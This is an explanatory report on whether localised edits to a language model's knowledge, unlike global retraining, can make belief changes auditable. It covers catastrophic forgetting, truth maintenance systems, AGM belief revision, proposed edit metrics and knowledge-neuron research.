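# Can localised updates make changes in an AI system's beliefs auditable?

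## What is the proposal, and what problem does it answer?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The claims in that text depend on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit in the network influences the units after it. Large models have billions of weights, which developers set by training. When a fact changes or turns out to have been wrong, developers can train the model further, but this may alter any of the weights, and it doesn't produce a readable list of the claims that changed. An alternative proposal is to use local edits, which are deliberate changes to a stated part of the system, each meant to alter a stated piece of knowledge. Somebody can then check each edit and undo it if necessary.

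### Weights and training

In a network of this kind the weights are the knowledge, as Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland put it in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016). The weights contain no readable entry such as "Rome is the capital of Italy". Even a specialist given a list of a model's weights would struggle to say what sort of model it was, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*.

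Training usually works by gradient descent. Each training example pairs an input with a wanted output, and a loss function L measures how far the network's actual output falls from it. For every weight w_i, the procedure computes how the loss would respond to a slight change in that weight alone, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w_i ← w_i − η · ∂L/∂w_i

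The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The rule applies to all the weights at once, so a single example slightly changes a great many of them.

Training on one new example can change a model's answers to other inputs, as a toy unit with two weights shows. The unit outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1, so the input (1, 0) gives 1, which we assume is correct. The unit is then trained on a new example, in which the input (1, 1) should give 4 but gives 2. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5, one step raises both weights to 2 and corrects the new answer. But (1, 0) now also gives 2, even though the step did not use that input. Weights of 1 and 3 would satisfy both examples, and gradient descent reaches them if training alternates between the two, but not if it uses only the new one.

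Developers apply this procedure at several stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and runs over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it follow instructions. Retraining is the broadest term and covers any training that may change all of a model's weights, whether it starts from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Developers normally freeze the weights after release. A chatbot that seems to remember its user uses notes stored in a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

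### Catastrophic forgetting

What happened to the input (1, 0) also happens to whole networks, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of a lion at a watering hole. Large weight changes made to store this urgent information can damage what the network had learned about other, less threatening animals.

A language model can completely lose its ability to do earlier tasks when it is trained on new ones. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn, including adding three-digit numbers and sorting digits. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

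For an audit, the location of the damage matters more than its size. In models of up to 1.4 billion weights, *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced forgetting mainly to the output embeddings (the weights that score each token as a candidate for the next word) of tokens that rarely appeared in the new data. A developer who tested only the subjects of the new data would be looking in the wrong place. Intervening during training prevented between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the stable configurations, while repairing the affected weights afterwards recovered under 5%.

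The amount of forgetting also depends on the kind of training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries answers and receives a score. Supervised fine-tuning taught the new task faster but disrupted more of the model's existing internal circuits. The study tested one model with 3 billion weights on one kind of task, scientific question-answering, so it is weak evidence that this difference holds in general.

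### The argument in premises

In this report, an AI model believes a claim if it asserts the claim and relies on it consistently across wordings and tasks. This definition doesn't imply that the model is conscious. A model that gives a drug's maximum dose as 40 mg when asked directly, but calculates a prescription using a maximum of 80 mg, has no settled belief about the dose. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats belief as an engineering abstraction, but its definition covers commitments that a system stores explicitly together with the evidence for them. This report uses a broader definition because the beliefs hardest to audit are in the model's weights and aren't stored explicitly.

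With that in hand, the argument for local updates runs as follows.

1. **Retraining changes beliefs that nobody listed.** This is an empirical claim. The forgetting experiments support it, though they measure lost accuracy and do not count altered beliefs. Its test is whether retraining with good records would be easier to audit.
2. **A local edit has a stated target and a stated boundary.** Part of this holds by construction, since an engineer can declare in advance which weights or memory entries an edit may touch (parameter locality). The rest is empirical: whether one can find and rewrite a single fact in an ordinary model, whether its consequences change with it, and whether a small update has only small effects.
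3. **People can record, test and reverse a change that has a boundary.** Recording is easy to grant. Testing and reversal are empirical matters, and they turn on whether an outsider can check an edit and undo it.
4. **Developers should therefore separate the revision of knowledge from global training.** This is a recommendation, and it rests on a value judgement, that auditability is worth some loss of accuracy or convenience. It also needs a workable design. Either one can build a network in which each fact has its own place, or one can keep the knowledge that changes outside the weights.

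The argument is valid only if "boundary" keeps one meaning throughout, and the meaning can easily shift. The engineer can guarantee a boundary on the weights in advance, but the tester needs a boundary on behaviour, so that answers on unrelated matters stay as they were (behavioural locality). A small change to the weights can change behaviour a lot. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and so raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). The edit repaired a known bug, so the improvement was welcome.

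### Cost, forgetting and auditability

Advocates recommend local updates for three reasons that they often run together.

One problem is cost. Updating a large model can cost millions of dollars, according to Inc. Russia's report on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Synapse generates synthetic news articles and questions about new events and trains an existing model further on them. On fictional events set between 2030 and 2035, it brought one Llama 3.1 model to 73.67% accuracy, against 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. This is cheaper than training from scratch, but it still requires a training run, and the updated models sometimes reproduced exact figures, such as wind speeds, less well.

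Another reason for local edits is to avoid forgetting, but that reason has weakened. Marek and colleagues had a model generate text before fine-tuning, then penalised any change in its predictions on that text during fine-tuning, a technique known as replay. They fine-tuned a model of about a billion weights on some 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and its scores on three general-knowledge and science tests hardly changed. Replay worked less well on a small model already trained close to its capacity, which had to lose old knowledge to gain new. LoRA, which confines the update to a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning in their tests.

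Auditability is a separate aim, and an update can achieve the other two without it. Suppose a hospital's supplier fine-tunes a model overnight on 10,000 new documents. The run is cheap, and replay preserves every old answer. But one document misprints the maximum dose of a new drug as 400 mg instead of 40 mg, and the model now asserts 400. The model had no earlier figure for that drug, so it has forgotten nothing. An auditor who compares the weights before and after finds a vast number of small differences, produced jointly by all 10,000 documents. She cannot tell from them that a dose is among the changes, or remove the bad document's effect and keep the rest.

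Retention tests can also miss changes on inputs they don't include. When the toy unit trains on both of its examples, it ends with weights of 1 and 3 and passes both checks, but its output for the untested input (0, 1) has changed from 1 to 3.

The converse also holds. An edit that deletes a claim on purpose makes the model forget something, and it can be perfectly auditable.

### Who argues for local correction

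*Kintsugi* (2026) states the proposal most plainly, for systems that store their knowledge as readable rules. It recommends "small, auditable KB edits rather than opaque retraining", where KB stands for knowledge base. It tested this approach in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Each failure pointed to a missing rule, an edit added the rule, and a verifier accepted the edit only if the target task improved and the protected tasks still worked. Three rounds of edits took one family of tasks after another from complete failure to complete success, with no regression on other tasks.

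*KARMA* (2026), a system for advertising agents, logs every edit with its values before and after and can restore a full snapshot. In *VeriPhy* (2026), which evaluates simulations of the physical world, a human reviewer "inspects readable objects rather than gradients". *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) also prefers an external store of beliefs, and contrasts it with editing weights.

These demonstrations are real, but none of them edits beliefs inside a network's weights. They show that people can audit changes to things they can read, which few would have doubted. Even for these readable changes, *KARMA* concedes that the effects of separate edits may interact when the model uses them. Li and colleagues want an audit trail for every belief update, but they also put it in an explicit layer outside the model, and they cite evidence that targeted edits to models cause unintended ripple effects.

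A more basic objection is that the weights may contain nothing local to edit. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an essay in ICLR Blogposts, argues that a network "enacts" a fact through transformations across many layers rather than storing it in one place. On this view, an edit suppresses the old answer without deleting it, which would explain why edited facts often come back. The essay is conceptual and reports no new experiment. If it is right, the stated target of an edit is a pattern of behaviour with no fixed location in the weights. One could still restore the original weights, but it would be much harder to bound the edit's effects.

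### The analogy with the brain

Advocates also appeal to biology. The undated essay *Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (III)* holds that when a prediction fails, the brain corrects only the part responsible and never rewrites its beliefs globally. An example from *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* shows the appeal of local correction. A person who learns something new about their own dog does not want to link it to all dogs.

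The neuroscience is more complicated. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposed that the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, in a pattern of activity that overlaps little with others. It then reinstates the memory in the neocortex many times, mixed with older material, and the neocortical connections change a little each time until the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus. Damage to the hippocampus therefore erases recent memories and spares remote ones, though in some severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more.

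So the brain does make wide, gradual changes, but it makes them later. The essay's appeal to synapses also conflates using local signals with making localised changes. Even if each synapse adjusts itself using only local signals, a single lesson may still alter synapses all over the cortex.

Singh and Schapiro (2026) note in their review, *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, that storing memories separately prevents interference but misses the regularities across them. They also report evidence against the simple two-way split, since the hippocampus itself seems to learn regularities within minutes.

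Researchers have applied the analogy to language models. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) compares a model's weights to the slow cortex, and its temporary use of the text it is given to the fast hippocampus. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes a design with both parts, calling the fast store "lossless but unintegrated" and the slow one "integrated but lossy". This is awkward for an auditor, because the store she can inspect is the fast one, which keeps entries separate. Knowledge becomes general when it is transferred into the weights, but every transfer blurs the entries together.

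### How serious is the lack of continual learning?

How urgent this is depends partly on whether models will keep learning after release, an ability known as continual learning. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited the lack of continual learning as his main reason for expecting slower progress. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032 (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). A contributor to the AI 2027 scenario replied with even odds by the end of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, who also replied, thought current systems differ from human learners in degree, needing more examples and judging their own work less reliably.

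Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI disagreed in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that the missing ability makes no difference to the current path of progress. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, quoted in Transformer, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in that claim, since he co-founded a company to build continual learners.

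Most of this dispute concerns timing and economic value, but it also bears directly on auditing. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) pointed out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single base model that does not change. Patel applied this to regulation in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, arguing that if a model updates every day, a check between training and release is no longer meaningful, and monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense. But a quarterly inspector would want to know what had changed since the last visit, and with daily global updates she would face about ninety updates with no list of what each one changed.

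Patel's favourite example also shows a limit of the proposal. He argues that nobody learns the saxophone from notes written by earlier beginners, however good the notes, because the experience has to accumulate in the player. Much of what people want models to learn at work is like this. A local edit needs a target that somebody can state, such as a dose or a capital city, so it doesn't suit a feel for an editor's taste, which nobody can write down in the record.

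## What would an auditable change of belief have to show?

An auditor needs a standard for judging the result of an edit, even when someone can state the edit's target. Programs that store their beliefs as separate sentences met a strict standard decades ago, and logicians later worked out what a rational change of belief requires in general.

Take a firm with its headquarters in Leeds. A system believes that the firm is British and keeps its accounts in pounds, and that Ruth Hale founded it. The firm then moves its headquarters to Oslo. After a good edit, the system should believe that the firm is Norwegian and keeps its accounts in kroner, and it should still name Ruth Hale as the founder. (The example assumes that a firm belongs to the country of its headquarters and uses that country's currency. Real firms are less tidy.)

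### Truth maintenance

A truth maintenance system stores a justification with each belief, listing the beliefs a program inferred it from. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes algorithms that use these records to update the beliefs step by step when somebody retracts an assumption. Doyle published a fuller account in 1979. The firm's records might look like this.

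| Belief | Justification |
|---|---|
| The headquarters is in Leeds | Assumption (source: company register) |
| The firm is British | The headquarters is in Leeds; Leeds is in Britain |
| The firm keeps its accounts in pounds | The firm is British; British firms use pounds |
| Ruth Hale founded the firm | Assumption (source: the firm's website) |

When a clerk retracts the Leeds assumption, the system looks for every justification that cites it. The belief that the firm is British has lost its only support, so the system withdraws it, and then withdraws the belief about pounds, which depended on it. The belief about the founder stays because its justification doesn't depend on Leeds. The clerk then enters Oslo, the program infers "Norwegian" and "kroner", and the system stores a justification for each. An auditor can see every belief that changed and why it changed.

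A belief survives the retraction if it has a second, independent justification. Suppose the program had also inferred that the firm was British from its place of incorporation. It would then keep that belief until somebody withdrew the incorporation record too, and the news from Oslo would produce a contradiction. Doyle's method, which he called dependency-directed backtracking, traces a contradiction back through the justifications to the assumptions behind it, so the program reconsiders only those assumptions.

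Circular support is harder to handle. If the program can also infer that a firm is British from its use of pounds, then "British" and "pounds" could keep justifying each other after the program drops its belief about Leeds. Doyle's algorithms prevent this by requiring every belief to have a well-founded basis, a chain of justifications that ends in assumptions the program still holds.

De Kleer (1986), in *An assumption-based TMS*, changed what the system records by labelling each belief with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. The label is {Leeds} for "British", {Oslo} for "Norwegian" and {Hale} for the belief about the founder. The system also marks {Leeds, Oslo} as inconsistent. Moving the firm means switching from the assumptions {Leeds, Hale} to {Oslo, Hale} and using the labels to see which beliefs now hold. The labels don't change, so the system doesn't have to retract anything.

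Accurate labels let an auditor predict the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. According to the lecture slides in TU Wien's *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems*, a label is sound if the belief follows from every set of assumptions listed. It is complete if every consistent set of assumptions that implies the belief includes one of the listed sets, and minimal if no listed set contains a needless assumption. An unsound label could make the auditor expect a belief to survive when it had lost its support, and an incomplete label could make her expect a loss that wouldn't happen.

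Labels can take a lot of computation to produce, because thirty assumptions have over a billion subsets and labels can grow accordingly. DeCoste (1991), in *CATMS*, compressed the labels to reduce this computation, but the program is then somewhat slower when it consults them.

Both kinds of system divide the work as de Kleer's paper describes, with a problem solver drawing the inferences and the truth maintenance system recording them. The records are trustworthy only if the solver passes on every inference it makes. A neural network produces no such record, so anyone who wants one has to reconstruct it from outside or build a system that produces it.

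### What logic requires and what it leaves open

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published AGM, the standard theory of belief revision, named after their initials. *Topic-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Parsia, 2009) sets it out in detail. The theory defines three operations on a belief set K, which is a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences.

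- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that now follows. It removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K * p, adds p while keeping the beliefs consistent.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision by means of the other two, where ¬p means "not p":

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise K by "the headquarters is in Oslo", one first removes "the headquarters is not in Oslo" and then adds the new sentence. The removal is difficult because K contains both "the headquarters is in Leeds" and "a firm has one headquarters", which together imply that the headquarters is not in Oslo. If both stay, they still imply the deleted sentence, so at least one has to go. Removing the Leeds sentence means that the firm has moved, while removing the rule means that it has a headquarters in each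 city. Both outcomes are consistent, and logic alone doesn't determine which sentence to remove.

AGM theory narrows the options with postulates, conditions that any rational revision should meet. The revised set must contain p (Success) and must be consistent if p is (Consistency). It may contain only what K + p contains (Inclusion), and if p doesn't conflict with K, revision just adds p (Vacuity). Logically equivalent versions of p must give the same result (Extensionality). The guiding idea is minimal change, which means giving up no more than necessary.

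The AGM postulates permit some very bad revisions. Parsia explains this with remainders, the largest subsets of K that no longer imply the sentence one wants to remove. There are usually several, and if one keeps only a single remainder, revision produces a belief set that contains every sentence in the language or its negation. After learning about Oslo, the system would also have a belief about whether Ruth Hale plays the violin. Full meet contraction instead keeps only what all the remainders share. When the news conflicts with K, revision then leaves only the news and its consequences, so the system loses its belief about the founder along with its belief about Leeds. Full meet revision nevertheless satisfies all eight AGM postulates, as Aravanis notes in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025), so an edit could pass every AGM test and still erase the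 belief about the founder.

The usual solution is to select some of the remainders, using a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, and keep only the beliefs they share. Beliefs that rank higher are given up later. If "a firm has one headquarters" ranks above "the headquarters is in Leeds", the edit removes the Leeds sentence, as intended. But Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain the ranking from users, data or experts.

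An auditable log must therefore record this choice, which another editor could have made differently without a logical error. An entry that reads only "added: headquarters in Oslo" would fit both outcomes. A usable entry also records that the editor withdrew the Leeds sentence and kept the one-headquarters rule, and names the person who decided this and her source.

AGM theory also lacks the justifications that truth maintenance records, so its belief sets don't distinguish conclusions from assumptions. Suppose the firm leaves Leeds and doesn't say where it has gone. A truth maintenance system withdraws "British" and "pounds", because they have lost their support. AGM contraction may keep both, since neither implies that the headquarters is in Leeds, and minimal change favours keeping as much as possible. An auditor would then find beliefs that nobody could justify any longer. To be auditable,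 a system that follows minimal change should still drop a belief when it loses its last justification.

### A formal boundary

Full meet revision can erase the founder because the postulates don't mention subject matter. Rohit Parikh proposed an extra postulate in 1999 to deal with this. In his example, finding out that he was wrong about where his children are shouldn't affect a man's beliefs about a forthcoming election in India.

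Parikh defined subject matter by vocabulary. Divide the basic terms of K into groups that don't overlap. The division splits K if there are sentences A₁ to Aₙ, each using terms from its own group only, which together imply everything in K:

K = Cn(A₁, …, Aₙ)

Here Cn stands for "all the logical consequences of". Parikh proved that, with a finite vocabulary, K always has exactly one finest splitting, whose groups nobody can divide further. His relevance criterion confines a revision to the groups that share a term with the new information. Suppose K splits into A and B, and p uses only terms from A's group. Then

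K * p = (Cn(A) *′ p) + B

where *′ is revision within A's vocabulary. B comes through unchanged. If A covers the firm's location and currency and B covers its founder, Ruth Hale is safe.

But applied naively, the criterion gets the Leeds example wrong. Suppose K settles every simple claim: the firm is in Leeds and not Oslo, is British and not Norwegian, and uses pounds and not kroner. These claims already imply the rules that connect them. For instance, if the firm is not in Oslo, it isn't in both cities. The finest splitting therefore puts each claim in its own group, despite the rules connecting them. Parsia shows the same effect in a belief set containing "roses are red", "violets are blue" and "sugar is sweet", which splits three ways even though two of the sentences are about the colours of flowers.

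News of Oslo then affects only the Oslo group, so the revised system believes that the firm has headquarters in both cities, is British and uses pounds. The edit is wrong even though it is as local as possible.

This can be fixed by submitting the rules together with the news, so that the input reads "the headquarters is in Oslo, a firm has one headquarters, a firm belongs to the country of its headquarters", and so on. This input shares terms with all the claims about location and currency but none with the claim about the founder, so the criterion now gives the right answer. The log should therefore include the rules that an editor holds fixed, because they are part of the edit.

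Parikh wanted to add the criterion to the postulates. Parsia argues that the postulates need no change, because they only state what any rational revision must satisfy, and one can instead build sensitivity to topic into the choice among remainders. He also extends the approach to inconsistent sets of beliefs, which matters for language models because they can contradict themselves.

On either view, an edit fails if it changes anything off topic, but it may also change too much while staying on topic, because claims on the same topic can be irrelevant to each other's truth. In Parsia's example, three conference papers may all be about Kant, although none of them bears on the truth of the others.

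### Sequences, cost and omniscience

AGM theory covers a single change of belief, but a working system goes through thousands, and each revision may alter the ranking that guides the next. The AGM postulates put almost no constraints on how that ranking changes. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates for sequences of revisions. One of them applies when a later report is more precise than an earlier one. Learning that the firm has moved to Norway, and then that it has moved to Oslo in Norway, should have the same result as learning only the second fact.

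Another bears on undoing an edit. If q contradicts p, then

(K * p) * q = K * q

If the edit p is "Oslo and not Leeds" and the auditor later reinstates Leeds as q, the postulate requires the result to equal K revised by "Leeds". K already contained that sentence, so the result is K itself, including the country, currency and founder. Full meet revision fails this requirement because the first step discards everything but Oslo, and reinstating Leeds brings back only Leeds. Aravanis gives a short proof that full meet revision violates the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Even where the postulate holds, it guarantees only that the beliefs return. The ranking may have changed, and a later edit may then turn out differently, so a full rollback also needs a saved copy of the ranking.

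Computing time is a more practical obstacle. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, which means that every known method takes exponentially longer in the worst case as the set of beliefs grows. Exact revision is therefore infeasible for large sets of beliefs, and it is poorly understood how approximations affect the theory's guarantees. Parikh proposed his criterion partly to reduce this computation, since the part of K that shares terms with the new information may be much smaller than the whole.

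The theory also assumes logical omniscience, which means that a believer accepts every logical consequence of its beliefs, including theorems that nobody has proved. No person or machine achieves this, so a tester cannot demand it of an edited model and has to decide how many steps of inference to require. The firm's country is one step from its headquarters and its currency is two, but its tax obligations may be ten steps away. The tester can't derive this limit from logic, a difficulty related to the objections that Peter Hase and colleagues have raised against model editing as a whole.

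### Does ordinary training already revise beliefs?

If ordinary training already followed the rules of belief revision, local edits would be less appealing. Aravanis proves a result of this kind for a narrow class of feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without loops. Every input is 0 or 1, and a threshold turns the single output into 0 or 1. Such a network computes a yes-or-no function of its inputs, which a logical formula can also express. Aravanis treats the consequences of that formula as the network's belief set.

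Each weight update may then take the network from one belief set, Kᵢ, to another, Kᵢ₊₁. According to the theorem, there are two sentences for every update, φᵢ and χᵢ, such that

Kᵢ₊₁ = (Kᵢ * φᵢ) ÷ χᵢ

where the revision satisfies the Darwiche–Pearl postulates and the contraction satisfies their counterparts for contraction. An earlier theorem by Aravanis established the same formula using full meet operations, and the new paper replaces them with better-behaved ones.

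The new theorem holds only if, as training proceeds, the set of inputs on which the network disagrees with any given later version of itself never gains a member. For yes-or-no outputs, this means the answer to each input changes at most once. The condition therefore excludes every run in which a network learns an answer and then forgets it, and such forgetting is one of the main reasons for wanting an audit. Aravanis considers the condition common in practice but "not guaranteed by design".

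His evidence is two small demonstrations. One network learned to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs were 1, and over four stages its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% without any answer changing twice. The other learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 30 images of 10 by 10 pixels and classified 29 of them correctly. It has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, but the accuracy figures cover only the 30 training images.

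The theorem would be of little use to an auditor even where it applies. The proof constructs the sentences φᵢ and χᵢ from the complete belief sets before and after the update, so she would need to know everything the network had come to believe before she could write them down. The construction also doesn't use gradient descent, so any other process that produced the same sequence of functions, including random changes to the weights, would receive the same description. Aravanis notes that any input can be encoded in binary and that a network with several outputs can be treated as several networks, but neither step would make the sentences short enough to read. The result shows that some training runs can be described as rational belief change, but it doesn't provide a log of the changes.

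### Measures for an edit

To test a language model, a tester has to ask it questions and count the answers instead of using the postulates. Let f(x) be the system's answer to question x before the edit, f′(x) its answer afterwards, and d a measure of how far two answers differ.

| Measure | What the tester computes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Target success | Share of direct questions for which f′(x) is the new answer | "Where is the firm's headquarters?" should give Oslo |
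| Generalisation | The same share for rewordings and other tasks that use the fact | "Which city is the firm run from?" should also give Oslo |
| Behavioural locality | Average d(f′(x), f(x)) over unrelated questions, ideally 0 | The founder should still be Ruth Hale |
| Propagation | Share of consequences for which f′(x) is the answer that now follows | Norway and kroner |
| Rollback | Distance between the system after an undo and the system before the edit, ideally 0 | Leeds, Britain and pounds should all return |
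| Log agreement | Difference between the actual output and the output that the logged entries account for, ideally 0 | The answer "Oslo" should come from the entry that the log names |

Most of these requirements have a counterpart in belief revision theory. Target success corresponds to the Success postulate, and behavioural locality is a test of Parikh's criterion. Propagation is logical closure limited to a finite list of consequences. Log agreement means that the log correctly records what each answer depends on, which is the information a truth maintenance system gets from its problem solver.

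The tester has to decide before the edit which questions should get new answers. If she classes "Which currency does the firm use?" as unrelated, a correct change to kroner will count as damage. If she leaves it out of the test, nobody will notice if the system still answers pounds. A truth maintenance system does this sorting automatically, using its recorded justifications. For a neural network, a person has to do it, and an auditor should be able to see how they did it.

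Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) turn several of these demands into formulas in *Transfiver*. Their design keeps everything a system learns from its user in a single editable state S, separate from the fixed weights. Edit(S, i, q) replaces the content at address i with q, and g(S, x) is the system's answer to x.

target(i, q) = Pr[ g(Edit(S, i, q), x) = q | x ∈ Xᵢ ]

locality(i, q) = E[ d( g(Edit(S, i, q), x), g(S, x) ) ], averaged over x ∈ X₋ᵢ

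rollback(i, q) = d_S( Undo(Edit(S, i, q)), S )

path(t) = ‖ Lₜ − L̂ₜ ‖

Xᵢ is the set of questions that depend on entry i, and X₋ᵢ is the set of unrelated questions. d_S measures the distance between two states. Lₜ is the list of scores the system gives its possible outputs at step t, before it picks one, and L̂ₜ is the same list rebuilt by adding up the contributions logged for each entry. A path value above zero means that something outside the log influenced the answer.

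Park and colleagues add a requirement that they call history sufficiency. If two histories leave the system with the same saved state, its future behaviour must be the same after both. To test this, one can save the state, load it into a fresh process, and give the original and the copy the same input. If they behave differently, the system is keeping information somewhere that the user can't see or edit.

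Their experiments test only part of this. The main one used 44 items from recorded conversations in which a user gave a value and later replaced it. Three open language models answered questions from four entries that the system selected. Leaving the old entry out of the model's prompt worked for one turn, but on the next turn the entry came back in 31 of the 44 items, and accuracy on the current value fell to between 43% and 52%. When the system retracted the old entry in the state itself, the entry never came back, and accuracy stayed between 66% and 71%. Saving and reloading the state gave the same view in all 44 items, but the saved file didn't yet include provenance, so an auditor couldn't use it to see where an entry came from.

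A separate test on artificial data gives good evidence that rollback works. When the researchers withdrew a group of entries and then restored them, the state matched the original exactly in all ten training runs. Withdrawal worked less well. In the nine runs that had kept two sets of facts apart, the model's output never showed that an answer had lost its support. The model answered from the other set instead, whereas a truth maintenance system would have withdrawn the conclusion.

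The paper reports no values for the target or locality formulas. The path value is zero by construction in the small model built for the purpose, because its output is the sum of the logged contributions. Park and colleagues give no path value for the three open language models, which have billions of weights of their own that could affect an answer. The formulas also don't cover rewordings or propagation. If the tester counted currency as unrelated, a system could get a perfect score on all four and still say that the firm in Oslo keeps its accounts in pounds.

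## How is a single fact found and rewritten in an ordinary model?

In the design by Park and colleagues, an editor changes an entry by naming its address. An ordinary language model has no such addresses, so an editor can't look up which weights produce the statement that a firm has its headquarters in Leeds. Since about 2020, researchers have developed methods for finding the weights behind a fact and for rewriting them, though the rewriting has so far worked better than the finding.

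### Feed-forward layers as memories

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates this list layer by layer. If h is the hidden state at one token's position, a layer computes

new h = h + a + m

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m comes from the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the hidden state of the last token determines the scores for possible next tokens.

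Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted each of these layers as a store of keys and values. Every unit i in the layer has a key kᵢ, made up of its incoming weights, and a value vᵢ, made up of its outgoing weights. For an input x the layer produces

m = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ) vₙ

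The product x·kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key, and f turns negative matches into zero. Each matching key adds its value to the output, and a better match adds more of it.

To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues randomly picked ten keys from each layer of a model with 16 layers and 4,096 keys per layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best, and graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in those texts. One key in the lowest layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the highest layer responded to text about television programmes. In the upper layers, a key's value tended to favour words that came next in the texts matching that key. The value's top word was the actual next word of the best-matching text in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

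These results don't mean that each fact has its own key. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer. The layer's prediction is also usually a mixture of values, since in every layer the top word of the combined output differed from the top word of every individual value in at least 68% of cases.

### Knowledge neurons

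Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, nevertheless looked for single units, or neurons, that express a particular fact. They used BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. Given the prompt "The capital of Ireland is __", they raised one neuron's activation from zero to its normal level w̄ and added up the effect on P, the probability of "Dublin":

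score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. If everything else stays fixed, the score is P(w̄) − P(0), the amount by which switching the neuron off would lower the probability.

Dai and colleagues repeated this with several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings, to exclude neurons that react only to a particular phrasing. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Two facts of different kinds, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

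The figure of about four neurons is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off until the average number of neurons fell between two and five. To edit a fact, they subtracted the vector for the old answer from these neurons' values and added a multiple of the vector for the new one. The new answer then ranked first in only 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

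In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less probable, but such interventions reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of test sentences. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but usually appears with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward weights store patterns of word use rather than knowledge, and call the knowledge neuron thesis "at best, an oversimplification".

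The parallel with grammar doesn't refute the thesis by itself, because a method that locates grammar may also locate facts. A better objection is that the interventions have weak effects. If four neurons contained the whole fact, switching them off should remove it, but in the experiments by Dai and colleagues the correct answer kept about 71% of its probability on average.

### Superposition

Another reason a fact need not have its own neuron is that networks can represent more features than they have neurons. They do this by giving each feature a direction, which is a particular combination of activations across several neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

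Suppose that two neurons have to represent three cities. The network could use these directions:

| City | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 1 | 0 |
| Oslo | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Turin | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a city, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that city's row, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. When only Leeds is active, the check for Leeds gives 1, while the checks for Oslo and Turin give −0.5, which becomes zero. The same applies to the other two cities. The scheme is reliable as long as the cities rarely appear together, because when Leeds and Oslo are both active, the checks for Leeds and Oslo each give only 0.5.

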